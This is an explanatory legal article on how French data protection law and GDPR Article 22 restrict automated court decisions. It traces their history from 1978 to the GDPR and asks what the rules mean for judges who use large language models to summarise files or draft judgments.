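# Bans on solely automated court decisions in French law and GDPR Article 22, and what they mean for judges who use large language models

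## What a court decides and where a language model can enter

French law and European Union law both restrict the use of automated processing in decisions about people. The French restriction dates back to the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978, whose Article 47 now has a separate paragraph for court decisions. The European restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawmakers wrote both texts before large language models (LLMs) came into general use. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes, summarises and answers questions in ordinary language. Judges in several countries now use LLMs to summarise case files, draft reasons and sometimes suggest an outcome. Whether the two rules permit this depends partly on how much of the decision the judge still makes.

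### The parts of a judgment

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and asks for the €900 deposit back. The landlord keeps the money, claiming that the tenant scratched the wooden floor. The court's file contains the lease, inventories from the days the tenant moved in and out, photographs, a repair estimate and the parties' letters.

The judge has to find the facts. The first inventory already mentions scratches near the window and the photographs are undated, so the judge finds that the landlord has not shown who damaged the floor. The judge also has to choose the legal rule. In simplified form, a landlord must return the deposit less the cost of any damage the landlord can prove. Applying that rule to the facts, the judge concludes that the landlord owes the full €900. The written judgment explains these steps in its reasons and ends with the operative part, the passage that orders the landlord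 to pay the tenant €900. A bailiff can enforce only the operative part. The reasons show the landlord why the defence failed and allow a court of appeal to check how the judge reached the decision.

Masaryk University's *Analyse de decision de justice*, a handout on reading French judgments, gives an even smaller example. Pierre accidentally breaks Paul's glasses. The Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, so Pierre must compensate Paul. The conclusion looks mechanical mainly because the example treats it as settled that Pierre broke the glasses. In the deposit case the rule is just as clear, but the parties disagree about who scratched the floor, and that is the whole dispute.

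*Article 455 of the French Code of civil procedure* requires a written judgment to summarize the parties' claims and arguments, give reasons, and state the decision in an operative part. *Motivation des décisions de justice* (Lacabarats, 2022) describes the duty to give reasons as an essential guarantee of good justice and finds it in the codes of Quebec, Lebanon, Madagascar, Benin and Senegal as well. Except in standard forms, a full set of reasons used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had worked through the case, because there was hardly any other way to produce one.

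*JUSTICE* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2026), a paper on generating Chinese judgments by machine, divides a judge's work into three stages: searching for statutes and earlier cases, forming a preliminary conclusion, and writing the judgment. The judgment itself is laid out in a different order. The judge decides who wins in the second stage, which leaves little trace on paper.

### How a language model drafts a ruling

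Developers train an LLM on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. Further training steers it towards answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. When a judge gives the model a case file and an instruction, the software joins them into one text. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Repeating the last two steps a few thousand times produces the text of a judgment.

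The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that a public chatbot's answer is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer". It also advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis because their reasoning is not convincing. That criticism was based on the chatbots of 2025 and applies less to better models, but the description of how chatbots produce text is less outdated.

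It also explains why one line of instruction is enough. Judgments follow a rigid pattern, and courts publish a great many of them. The file supplies the names, dates and sums. A text that opens with the tenant's claim and the landlord's defence, then gives reasons, normally ends with an order, so the model will produce an outcome even if nobody has given it one. Researchers rely on this. For example, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt with the question of how a US, English or Irish court should decide, followed by the facts, a summary of the legal issue and the arguments.

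De Cooman (2025), in *Commentaire du Règlement UE sur l'intelligence artificielle*, distinguishes the expert systems of the 1980s, which deduced new facts from known ones by formal logic, from the statistical prediction of rulings in the 2010s and the text generators of the 2020s. Expert systems and predictors gave the judge a conclusion or a percentage, and the judge still had to write the judgment, whereas an LLM can write the reasons as well as the conclusion.

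Wu and colleagues tested their method on Chinese criminal cases, using small models that are far from the strongest available. Before any special training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.94 out of 1 for naming the right charge but only 0.64 for matching the real prison term. The full method raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.71. The model was still much weaker on the prison term, which is where a judge has most discretion. The test was also easier than deciding a case in court, because the model started from a single description of the facts, whereas the judge in the deposit case starts from two conflicting ones.

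Good prose in a draft judgment is weak evidence that the law in it is right. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) says that models trained by imitation pick up the "stylistic surface of legal texts" without necessarily getting the law right. The best-known failure is hallucination, output that has no support in the source material. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, describes two forms. A draft may contradict the file, for instance by putting the deposit at €1,900, or it may add something false, such as a precedent that does not exist. A judge can catch either by checking. Omissions are harder to notice, as when every detail in a draft is correct but it leaves out the scratches in the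 first inventory.

### Drafting aids and decision aids

An LLM can do a small or large part of the work at each step of the deposit case.

| Step | The judge's task | A modest contribution | A large contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found | Settle who scratched the floor | A chronology and a list of disputed points | A finding that the tenant did it |
| Law chosen | Identify the rule on deposits and proof | Statutes and earlier rulings to read | A choice between two readings of the rule |
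| Law applied | Work out what the landlord owes | A check of the arithmetic | A proposed result |
| Reasons | Explain the result | Wording for a result the judge has fixed | Arguments for a result the model has produced |
| Operative part | Order payment | The standard formula | The sum itself |

A *drafting aid* is a tool that words or arranges a ruling after the judge has chosen the outcome. A *decision aid* is a tool that proposes the outcome, or an assessment that the outcome depends on. A tool that produces a chronology or search results is neither, as long as its output leaves the disputed points open. If the parties dispute whether the tenant damaged the floor, a tool that states in its summary of the file that the tenant did so is a decision aid, even if it is labeled a summary tool.

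The same LLM can be a drafting aid or a decision aid. It is a drafting aid if the judge types "the claim succeeds in full because the landlord has not proved the damage; write the reasons", and a decision aid if the judge types "write the judgment", even though the two drafts may be identical. Wu and colleagues built a system that separates deciding from drafting. One component predicts the applicable articles, the charge, the prison term and the fine, and a second model writes the document around that prediction. If a judge made those decisions instead of the first component, the system would be a drafting aid.

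A working group at the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, surveyed what AI could do for the court and treated decision aids separately from other uses. It saw uses in sorting and enriching documents, analysing the parties' submissions, searching case law and drafting. It found no need for decision aids, partly because the court's judges are so specialised. Its drafting category ranges from tools that make style uniform to tools that look for similar cases already decided or help with long series of near-identical disputes. The group observed that such tools raise more ethical questions the more they can affect the decision. That seems right, because a draft modelled on the last fifty deposit cases also suggests an outcome for the next one.

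The available figures indicate that courts use generative AI mostly for modest tasks. CEPEJ surveyed its network in October 2025 and received 33 answers from the 43 member states it asked. Of these, 46 per cent confirmed that their courts use generative AI, mainly to summarise documents and for other editorial help, and none mentioned using it to estimate legal outcomes numerically. Off-the-shelf products such as Copilot or ChatGPT were more common than tailored ones. The survey covers only what respondents know about, which may not include a judge's private use of a chatbot.

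CEPEJ also keeps a catalogue of AI tools for justice, both generative and non-generative. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026) reproduces it as it stood on 19 February 2026. "Decision support" is the largest category, with 70 systems, compared with 37 for document search, 17 for recording, transcription and translation, and 4 for predicting the outcome of litigation. The category name does not show how many of the 70 propose a result.

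The modest uses are likely to grow into larger ones in cases like the deposit case. CEPEJ recommends that courts introduce generative AI in phases, starting with administrative work. In the last phase, and only in highly standardised procedures, a model could propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law, while a person would still make every legal determination. For pilot projects, CEPEJ suggests payment orders, small claims and similar matters in which all the evidence is documentary.

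### Personal data, profiling and the controller

Both bans belong to data protection law, which defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The tenant's name, bank details, letters and rent history all qualify, and so does the judge's finding about who damaged the floor. Almost any file involving a private individual is full of personal data, so an LLM that summarises the file is processing them. The definition looks stable for now. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states have agreed to keep the definition.

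*Profiling*, a narrower term, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as behaviour, reliability or economic situation. A program profiles a tenant if it uses late rent payments and earlier disputes to rate how careful the tenant is likely to have been. Putting the lease and the letters in date order also involves processing personal data, but it is not profiling.

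The *controller* is the person or body that determines "the why and how" of the processing (ISW Legal, *Article 4 — Definitions*, short version). The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller. When a court system buys and installs a tool, the controller will normally be a public body, such as the court or the ministry responsible for it. It is less clear who the controller is when a judge pastes a file into a private chatbot account, because the court did not choose the tool and the company that runs it may keep the text for its own purposes.

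### Two bans with different triggers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, such a decision is allowed if the person expressly consents, if it is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards in each case.

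Under Article 47 of the French act, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

The French rule's paragraph on courts does not contain the word "solely", although people often describe the rule as a ban on solely automated judgments. Under *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), the text of a parallel provision for criminal matters, an automated evaluation may not be the basis (*fondement*) of a court decision, while the next sentence provides that it may not be the sole basis (*seul fondement*) of any other decision.

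If a program in the deposit case calculates what the landlord owes from the lease and the inventories, and issues the order without a judge looking at it, that is a solely automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers. The French paragraph on courts does not obviously apply, since the program has evaluated the floor and the contract, not anyone's personality. The result is different if a judge studies the whole file and writes the judgment unaided, but relies on a score for the tenant's carefulness in finding that the tenant caused the scratches. On the plain wording of Article 22, the judge's own work takes the decision outside the ban. The French rule still applies, because a personality evaluation has become part of the basis for a ruling on someone's behaviour.

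The European ban depends on how much a human contributed to the decision, while the French ban depends on what the processing was meant to evaluate. Almada and Dymitruk (2020), in *Privacy and Data Protection Constraints to Automated Decision-Making in the Judiciary*, called the French rule the sharpest restriction on judicial automation in the EU. It is stricter than the European ban because a judge's involvement does not make the prohibited processing lawful, but it is also narrower because it does not cover processing unrelated to personality.

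Neither rule fits an LLM well. Nobody builds a general-purpose model to evaluate a tenant's personality, but the draft it produces may well describe the tenant as careless or the landlord's account as unreliable. A judge is also nearly always involved, even if they only type the instruction and sign the result.

Official guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name and tells them always to read the underlying documents. CEPEJ likewise leaves judges exclusively responsible for their decisions. These rules establish who answers for a ruling, but not what happened between searching and writing, when the preliminary conclusion forms. The judge in the deposit case might ask a model for a complete judgment, read it, find it sensible, correct a date and sign. The judge would be responsible for that ruling, but the rules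 don't settle whether the judge or the model decided the case.

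## The first French ban and its European copy, 1978 to 2004

The French rule grew out of a dispute about government files. In the early 1970s the administration was planning SAFARI, a system that would have identified each person by a single number across all public registers. *Le Monde* attacked the plan in 1974 in an article by Philippe Boucher, "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"). In *Données personnelles et société de l'information*, a report to the prime minister, Braibant (1998) recalls that the article echoed George Orwell's *1984* and that people in several European countries expected the state to intrude on private life. The prime minister at the time of the article forbade departments to link any more files without permission and asked the justice minister to set up a commission.

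That body, the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), is often called the Tricot commission after its rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. It found few actual abuses. Private agencies, for example, were already offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use automated files. The commission was worried about the scale of the planned files. The health insurance funds had computer records on ten million people and expected to have them on thirty million. The Justice Ministry wanted automated files on prisoners and on all young people in the care of the juvenile justice service.

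The commission also worried about how people would use the results. It wrote that computers had a reputation for never being wrong, yet a computer cannot be surprised by a false premise or an unfair inference. Its output would still carry authority, and whoever had used the machine would usually have an interest in invoking it. The commission accepted that officials could use a computer to inform and prepare a decision, provided they really exercised their own judgment before deciding. It considered relying entirely on a computer to assess human situations an abdication (*démission*). It made an exception for decisions that were automatic anyway, and regarded payroll processing as harmless because it applies precise rules to objective data.

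In a bill they introduced in October 1977, Communist senators argued more bluntly that computing could become a weapon of a police state and could produce a stereotyped image of a person that contradicted what the person was really like.

### "Basis" and "sole basis"

Parliament finished its work on 21 December 1977, and the act bears the date of 6 January 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen. Article 2 follows directly. It has two sentences, one for courts and one for everybody else, which match almost word for word:

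| Courts | Administrative and private decisions | In English |
|---|---|---|
| *Aucune décision de justice* | *Aucune décision administrative ou privée* | No court decision / No administrative or private decision |
| *impliquant une appréciation sur un comportement humain* | the same | involving an assessment of human behaviour |
| *ne peut avoir pour fondement* | *ne peut avoir pour seul fondement* | may have as its basis / as its sole basis |
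| *un traitement automatisé d'informations* | the same | automated processing of information |
| *donnant une définition du profil ou de la personnalité de l'intéressé* | the same | giving a definition of the profile or personality of the person concerned |

The two sentences of Article 2 differ only in the kind of decision they cover and in the word *seul* ("sole"), which appears in the second. Suppose a judge must decide whether to place a sixteen-year-old in a closed institution, and the file contains a social worker's report and a computer-generated profile that labels the boy unstable. Under the first sentence, the judge may not base the placement on the profile, even if the social worker's report and the hearing support the same conclusion. Under the second, a private school may use the same profile to refuse the boy a place, as long as the decision also rests on something else. Article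 2 did not specify how much else was needed, so a head teacher who reads the profile and then glances at one letter has arguably used two bases. Every later rule built on the word "solely" has the same weakness.

Courts could still use computers under Article 2. Article 30 of the same act expressly allowed them to process information about offences and convictions automatically. A printed list of a defendant's convictions is a record, but a program that used the list to describe the defendant as a habitual offender would have produced the kind of profile that Article 2 referred to.

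It is less certain what a judge could do with a profile already in the file. Article 2 forbade the judge to base the decision on the profile, but it did not forbid the judge to read it or anyone to produce it. A judge who was influenced by a profile but did not mention it in the reasons would have left little evidence of a breach.

Neither the act nor the commission's chapter on the dangers of computing explains why courts got the stricter rule. The two separate sentences were already in the text that the Sénat adopted at first reading on 17 November 1977, so the difference was hardly a last-minute drafting slip. The most likely reason is practical. The commission thought that social security, hospitals, banks and the tax service could not handle their millions of files as quickly or reliably without computers, and a complete ban on automated profiles would have disrupted some of that work.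 Courts assessed people one at a time, after hearing them, and did not depend on such profiles, so a complete ban disrupted their work very little. It also kept computers' reputation for infallibility from influencing decisions that could put someone in prison. This explanation is an inference from the commission's general reasoning, and lawmakers may have had other motives.

### The right to contest the reasoning

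Article 3 of the 1978 act gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and the reasoning (*raisonnements*) used in automated processing whose results were used against them. This right was broader than the ban because it applied even if the processing produced no profile and was not the sole basis of a decision. If a landlord kept a deposit because of a computer's repair estimate, the tenant could ask for both the figures and the method used to calculate the total. Articles 34 to 36 separately covered the right to obtain a copy of one's data and have errors corrected.

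The idea came from the Commission Informatique et libertés, which devoted part of its last chapter to disputing the "truths" that come out of computers. Its main example was the large planning models that public bodies used for transport or river basins. The commission observed that the official in charge usually cannot take such a model apart and has only common sense to set against an impressive display of science, so the specialists who built the model tend to acquire the power to decide. It therefore wanted officials never to rely on a model's conclusions alone, and wanted the builders to disclose their data and every intellectual step behind the program. It also wanted a record of the method kept in the archives when processing had appreciable consequences for people.

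All this assumed that somebody could state the reasoning. That was realistic for a 1970s program, because a programmer had written its rules. An LLM can explain its answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation that led to the answer.

### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

For most of two decades, the ban existed mainly in France. Directive 95/46/EC of 24 October 1995 made it European law and required member states to bring their data protection laws into line. Braibant describes the Directive's two main aims as protecting individuals and letting personal data move freely between member states.

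The borrowing is clearest in the European Commission's first proposal, from 1990, which would have given people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct on the sole basis of automated processing defining their profile or personality. The proposal turned the second sentence of the French Article 2 into an individual right, but it had no counterpart to the first sentence, which covered courts.

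The final version, Article 15, moved further from the French wording. It gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision that produced legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if the decision was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate certain personal aspects. It listed performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples. The test of legal or significant effects replaced the French requirement that the decision itself involve an assessment of human behaviour.

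Article 15 also added exceptions, which the French text did not have. It allowed a solely automated decision in connection with a contract if the decision granted what the person had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. A national law could also authorise such decisions if it laid down safeguards. These exceptions suited an economy in which, as Braibant observed, the threat no longer came only from the state's central computers. Ordinary companies now kept dozens of databases of named people, and some firms did nothing but collect and sell information about people's habits.

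The general wording of Article 15 could still cover a civil judgment produced by a machine alone, because such a judgment has legal effects. It did not cover a judge who relied partly on an automated profile, the case the French legislature had singled out. The Directive also excluded the state's activities in criminal law, where courts most often assess behaviour. That exclusion, together with the aim of building a common market, may explain why the Directive left out the French rule on courts.

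The narrower rule was poorly suited to one of the European Commission's own concerns. Explaining its amended proposal in 1992, the Commission warned that a machine's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight. This is now called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But a person who gives the output too much weight still takes part in the decision, so the word "solely" seems to put that case outside the ban. Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced Article 15 in 2018, kept the word.

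### The French rewrite of 2004

Member states had until October 1998 to adapt their laws, and France was almost six years late. Braibant delivered his report in March 1998, the Assemblée nationale passed a bill at first reading in January 2002, and the new law came on 6 August 2004. *Loi no 2004-801 du 6 août 2004* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2004) kept the 1978 act but replaced its opening articles. Articles 2 to 5 now covered the act's scope and definitions, and the ban moved to Article 10.

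The new wording was largely settled by 2002. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la protection des personnes physiques* (2002) still has *fondement* (basis) without *seul* (sole) in the sentence on courts, as does the final law. France therefore followed the Directive for other decisions but kept its stricter rule for judges. The description of the forbidden processing changed from processing that gave "a definition of the profile or personality" to processing of personal data intended to evaluate certain aspects of the person's personality (*destiné à évaluer certains aspects de sa personnalité*).

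The 2004 wording widened the rule in one respect. A score for a single trait, such as impulsiveness, might not have amounted to a definition of someone's personality under the 1978 text, but it does evaluate an aspect of it. The rule also became narrower, because the word "profile" remained only in the sentence on other decisions, and because the test was now the purpose of the processing rather than what it delivered. A tool built for another purpose that happens to describe a defendant as impulsive therefore fell more easily under the 1978 wording than the 2004 wording. Lawmakers in 2004 had little reason to dwell on this, since software that evaluated personality had usually been designed to do so.

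For all other decisions, Article 10 adopted the Directive's test of legal effects but left out its alternative test, whether the decision significantly affected the person in some other way. Under a legal fiction, a decision on concluding or performing a contract did not count as based solely on automated processing if the person had been able to comment, even if a computer had done everything. The final law extended this fiction to decisions that granted the person's request. Neither exception applied to courts.

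The right to contest the reasoning became narrower. It moved to Article 39, among the rights of access, and now covered the logic of the processing only where a decision based on that processing had legal effects for the person.

### Few traces in practice

The 1978 act also created a data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Public bodies needed its opinion before starting most automated files on people, and companies had to send it a declaration. If the CNIL did not answer a public body within two months, or four after an extension, the law treated its opinion as favourable.

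According to its *16e rapport d'activité 1995* (1996), the CNIL dealt with 2,643 requests for an opinion in 1995 and tacitly approved 2,327 of them by staying silent. It issued 13 unfavourable opinions, ten of which concerned student health insurers that wanted to process lists of pupils in their last school year together with the pupils' national identification numbers. It also turned down six declarations from the private sector. Its summary of these 19 cases lists reasons including excessive data, overlong storage and tax secrecy, but does not mention Article 2.

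The CNIL was dealing with profiling, or something close to it. It discussed four of the six rejected declarations in a chapter called "Les portraits-robots", the French term for identikit pictures. One came from the supermarket chain Carrefour, which wanted a file for vetting payments by cheque. The CNIL objected that Carrefour was collecting more information than this purpose required, and accepted the file in 1996 after changes. That kind of objection was much easier to make in advance than one based on Article 2, because a declaration listed the data a company meant to store. Article 2 was about decisions that someone would take later, and the CNIL could not tell from a declaration how much a cashier or a bank clerk would rely on the result.

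Judgments from these years that apply the rule on court decisions are hard to find. A judge could have broken the rule only by using an automated personality profile, and the Justice Ministry's projects of the 1970s were registers of people, not programs for assessing them. A defendant would also have had to discover that the judge had relied on such a profile.

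## Article 22 of the GDPR and whether it binds courts, from 2016

The European Union adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016 to replace the 1995 Directive. Unlike a directive, a regulation applies without national laws to put it into effect, so the same Article 22 has applied throughout the EU since May 2018. Like Article 15 of the Directive, it sets out a right followed by exceptions and safeguards, but lawmakers changed some of the wording in ways that matter for courts.

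Most readings of Article 22 start from the Article 29 Working Party's *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP251. The EU's data protection authorities met in this working party until the GDPR took effect. It revised the guidelines in February 2018, and they do not bind any court.

### What paragraph 1 covers

Paragraph 1 has three elements: a decision, a basis that is solely automated, and a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

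The GDPR does not define *decision*. Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, states only that a decision may include a measure. The operative part of a judgment is a decision on any reading. A refusal of legal aid and the rejection by registry software of a claim that arrived a day late are probably decisions too. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the word broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores.

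The second element is wider than it was in 1995. Article 15 of the 1995 directive covered only processing intended to evaluate personal aspects of someone, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other kinds of processing count too. The Article 29 Working Party took that view, giving the example of speeding fines based only on camera evidence. These are automated decisions but need not involve profiling, although they would if the amount of the fine depended on the driver's record. A program that calculates what a landlord owes from a lease and two inventories is similar to the fine based only on camera evidence. Recital 71 still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", which gives some support to a narrower reading, but a recital cannot override the article it explains.

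A judgment ordering the landlord to pay €900 has legal effects for both sides. The landlord owes a debt that a bailiff can enforce, and the tenant has the right to collect it. Paragraph 1 does not require the effect to be harmful, so the winner is protected too. But it protects only natural persons, so if the landlord is a company, only the tenant can rely on Article 22.

The other kind of effect matters mainly for decisions made around a judgment, such as scheduling. The 1995 text covered decisions that "significantly" affected a person, and the GDPR added "similarly", so the impact must now be comparable to that of a legal effect. The working party suggested asking whether the decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Suppose a scheduling program puts the tenant's claim at the back of a two-year queue. The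 tenant's legal rights don't change, but a tenant who needs the €900 for the next flat may give up or settle for half. A delay that long could well be significant enough, but a delay of a week would not be.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Paragraph 2 lifts the ban in three situations. In a 2017 Maastricht University editorial, *Towards invention of Dworkin's Hercules?*, Maja Brkan considered whether these exceptions could apply to court rulings and found that two could not.

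The first exception covers decisions necessary for a contract between the person and the controller. The controller of a court's processing is normally the court or a ministry, and people do not make a contract with a court to obtain a judgment. The contract in the deposit dispute is between the tenant and the landlord.

The second exception requires EU or national law to authorise the decision and lay down suitable safeguards. Brkan knew of no such law for judgments at the time, which left the third exception, the person's explicit consent. Consent fits litigation badly because only one party has to give it. If a tenant sues a company, Article 22 requires only the tenant's consent, and the company would have to accept a machine's ruling without having agreed to it. Brkan concluded that the drafters obviously did not have judicial decisions in mind, since a balanced rule would have required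 both parties to agree.

Consent is also unreliable under Recital 43 of the GDPR where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the controller is a public authority. For example, a tenant who can have an automated ruling next week or a judge's ruling next year is under pressure to accept the automated one.

Authorisation by law is therefore the realistic route. For example, a parliament could allow a program to decide undisputed claims up to €1,000, and Article 22 would not prevent this if the safeguards were adequate, so it does not guarantee litigants a human judge. That guarantee has to come from a constitution, the right to a fair trial, or national legislation.

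Paragraph 3 gives people the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. These safeguards are compulsory minimums only for the contract and consent exceptions. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own "suitable measures", which the article does not list. Recital 71 fills part of the gap by mentioning the same three rights and an explanation of the decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch data protection authority regards an explanation as a way to check whether the processing was lawful and accurate, and to use the other rights.

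Court procedure already offers similar safeguards, because parties may argue their case and often appeal. Small claims have less protection, because in France a party generally cannot appeal in a dispute worth up to €5,000 and can only challenge the judgment on points of law before the Cour de cassation. If a law automated rental deposit cases and relied on ordinary appeals as its safeguard, most tenants would have no human to re-examine the facts.

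Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Even where an exception applies, a solely automated decision may not use such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Court files contain a lot of sensitive data. If the tenant writes that a wheelchair caused the marks on the floor, a routine deposit case then depends on health data. Article 9 of the GDPR separately allows courts to use sensitive data when they act in their judicial capacity, but paragraph 4 does not include that ground. A judge may therefore rely on the letter about the wheelchair, but a program deciding alone needs further authority to do so.

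### Prohibition or right

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions outright or only lets people object to them. The wording favours the second view, because the article refers to a "right" and appears in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, the person whom the data concern. This view also had a national precedent in the UK's Data Protection Act 1998. According to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, that Act contained no general prohibition but let people send a written notice requiring a controller not to make such a decision about them.

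The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person takes any action. It relied on recital 71, which says automated decisions "should be allowed" in three exceptional situations, implying that they are otherwise not allowed. The consent exception also supports this reading, because a ban that applied only to people who objected would have little need for an exception for people who had agreed.

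The CJEU settled the matter in *SCHUFA*, holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and that the person need not invoke it. A right that depended on an objection would be almost useless in court, because a party who receives a signed judgment usually cannot tell whether a judge or a model decided the case, and so has no reason to object.

### Courts as controllers

Article 22 does not exempt courts, and under recital 20 the GDPR applies to the "activities of courts and other judicial authorities". The leading judgment on how the GDPR applies to courts is the CJEU's *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), case C-245/20, which did not involve AI.

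In October 2018 a lawyer, X, represented a client, Z, at a hearing before the Dutch Council of State. A journalist who approached them had papers from the case file, including X's name and address and Z's national identification number. The court's communication department gave journalists copies of such papers on the day of a hearing and destroyed them that evening. X and Z asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, to take action against the court. The authority replied that it had no power to do so, and a district court asked the CJEU whether that was right.

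The CJEU first confirmed that courts are subject to the GDPR. The regulation applies to automated processing of personal data, whoever carries it out, unless one of its own exclusions applies. The judges contrasted it with the EU directive on access to environmental information, which does not apply to courts. They did not discuss Article 22, but their reasoning readily extends to it. A civil court that let a program decide a deposit case would be making a solely automated decision with legal effects, and would need one of that article's exceptions, like any other controller.

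Two provisions could change that result. Under Article 2(2)(d), the GDPR does not apply when competent authorities process data to investigate or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out sentences. A separate directive covers this work, including that of criminal courts. The exclusion does not affect civil disputes.

The other provision, Article 23(1)(f), allows EU or national law to restrict several GDPR rights, including the one in Article 22, to protect "judicial independence and judicial proceedings". Such a restriction requires a legislative measure, which need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution demands one. It must also respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Restricting access to a judge's notes makes sense, since disclosure could put pressure on the judge. It is much harder to see how protecting judicial independence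 could require automated rulings. A government that wanted such rulings would do better to use the exception in Article 22 itself, which was written to let the law authorise automated decisions.

### Who can supervise a judge

The GDPR applies to courts, but under Article 55(3) data protection authorities have no power over the processing operations of courts "acting in their judicial capacity". Case C-245/20 concerned the scope of that phrase, because a court's press office is not deciding a case when it hands out copies of documents.

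The CJEU read the exemption in Article 55(3) broadly. The article is meant to protect the independence of judges, which means more than freedom from interference in a particular ruling. The exemption therefore covers all processing in the course of a court's judicial activity if outside supervision could influence the judges' independence or weigh on their decisions, even indirectly. Choosing which papers to show to journalists met that test. Whether the court had been allowed to hand over the identification number was a separate question about the lawfulness of the processing and did not affect who could supervise it.

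If lending papers to the press falls within judicial capacity, then a judge's use of an LLM to summarise evidence or draft reasons must too. Neither the French CNIL nor any other data protection authority could then order a judge to stop using a model for deposit cases. This reasoning does not extend to the CNIL's powers over companies that sell such tools, or over a ministry that processes data for its own purposes.

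Z had objected that this left a gap, because Article 55(3) removes the authority's power without requiring member states to provide another form of supervision. The CJEU rejected the argument. It held that lawmakers had meant only to rule out supervision by an external authority, and recital 20 envisages special bodies within the judicial system. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, that a complainant might reasonably want somebody outside the disputed division to decide. When the Dutch authority forwarded the complaints from X and Z, they went to an advisory committee that the administrative courts had set up, and then to the president of the division whose practice was in dispute, who adopted a new policy on access to files. Arrangements vary widely across Europe, and in some countries courts have little or no data protection supervision.

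A litigant can also turn to the ordinary courts, either through an appeal, where one is available, or under Article 79 of the GDPR, which gives people a judicial remedy against a controller that has infringed their rights. National procedure largely determines whether an infringement of Article 22 makes a judgment void, voidable or merely open to a claim for damages, since the GDPR does not.

### Criminal courts

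Criminal cases fall under Directive (EU) 2016/680, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. It covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Because it is a directive, defendants rely mainly on the national laws that implement it.

Article 11 explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions, so there was never the same doubt about whether it created a prohibition or a right. The only exception is authorisation by EU or national law, so a defendant cannot consent to being sentenced by a machine. Brkan described the Directive as "even stricter" than the GDPR for this reason. The Directive also requires the authorising law to give the person at least a right to human intervention, while Article 22 sets no such minimum for decisions authorised by law.

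In other respects Article 11 is looser. It applies to decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect on the person or significantly affect them. A program that automatically released certain defendants before trial would have no adverse legal effect on them, though it would arguably affect them significantly. Article 11 also allows decisions based on sensitive data if suitable safeguards exist, whereas the GDPR additionally requires consent or a substantial public interest. But unlike Article 22, it bans any profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, even if a judge makes the final decision.

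Like the GDPR, the Directive denies data protection authorities power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. The test for human involvement is also the same for a criminal judge as under the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party considered its GDPR guidance relevant to the Directive wherever the two texts are similar, and both ban decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

### Full and partial automation

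How much these bans matter in practice depends on how courts automate. Almada and Dymitruk distinguish full from partial automation of judicial decisions by the degree of automation and the level of human involvement, and divide partial automation into two models. They look for a legal basis for both full and partial automation, which is useful because a court still has data protection duties when Article 22 does not apply. A judge who uses an LLM to summarise a tenant's letters is far from full automation, but the court still needs a lawful ground for processing the letters, has to keep them secure and may not use more data than necessary.

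They also argue that a lawful ground is not enough on its own, because data protection rules, privacy law and the limits of the technology still constrain the system. French law has treated court decisions separately since 1978, so their description of the French rule as based on Article 22 needs qualification.

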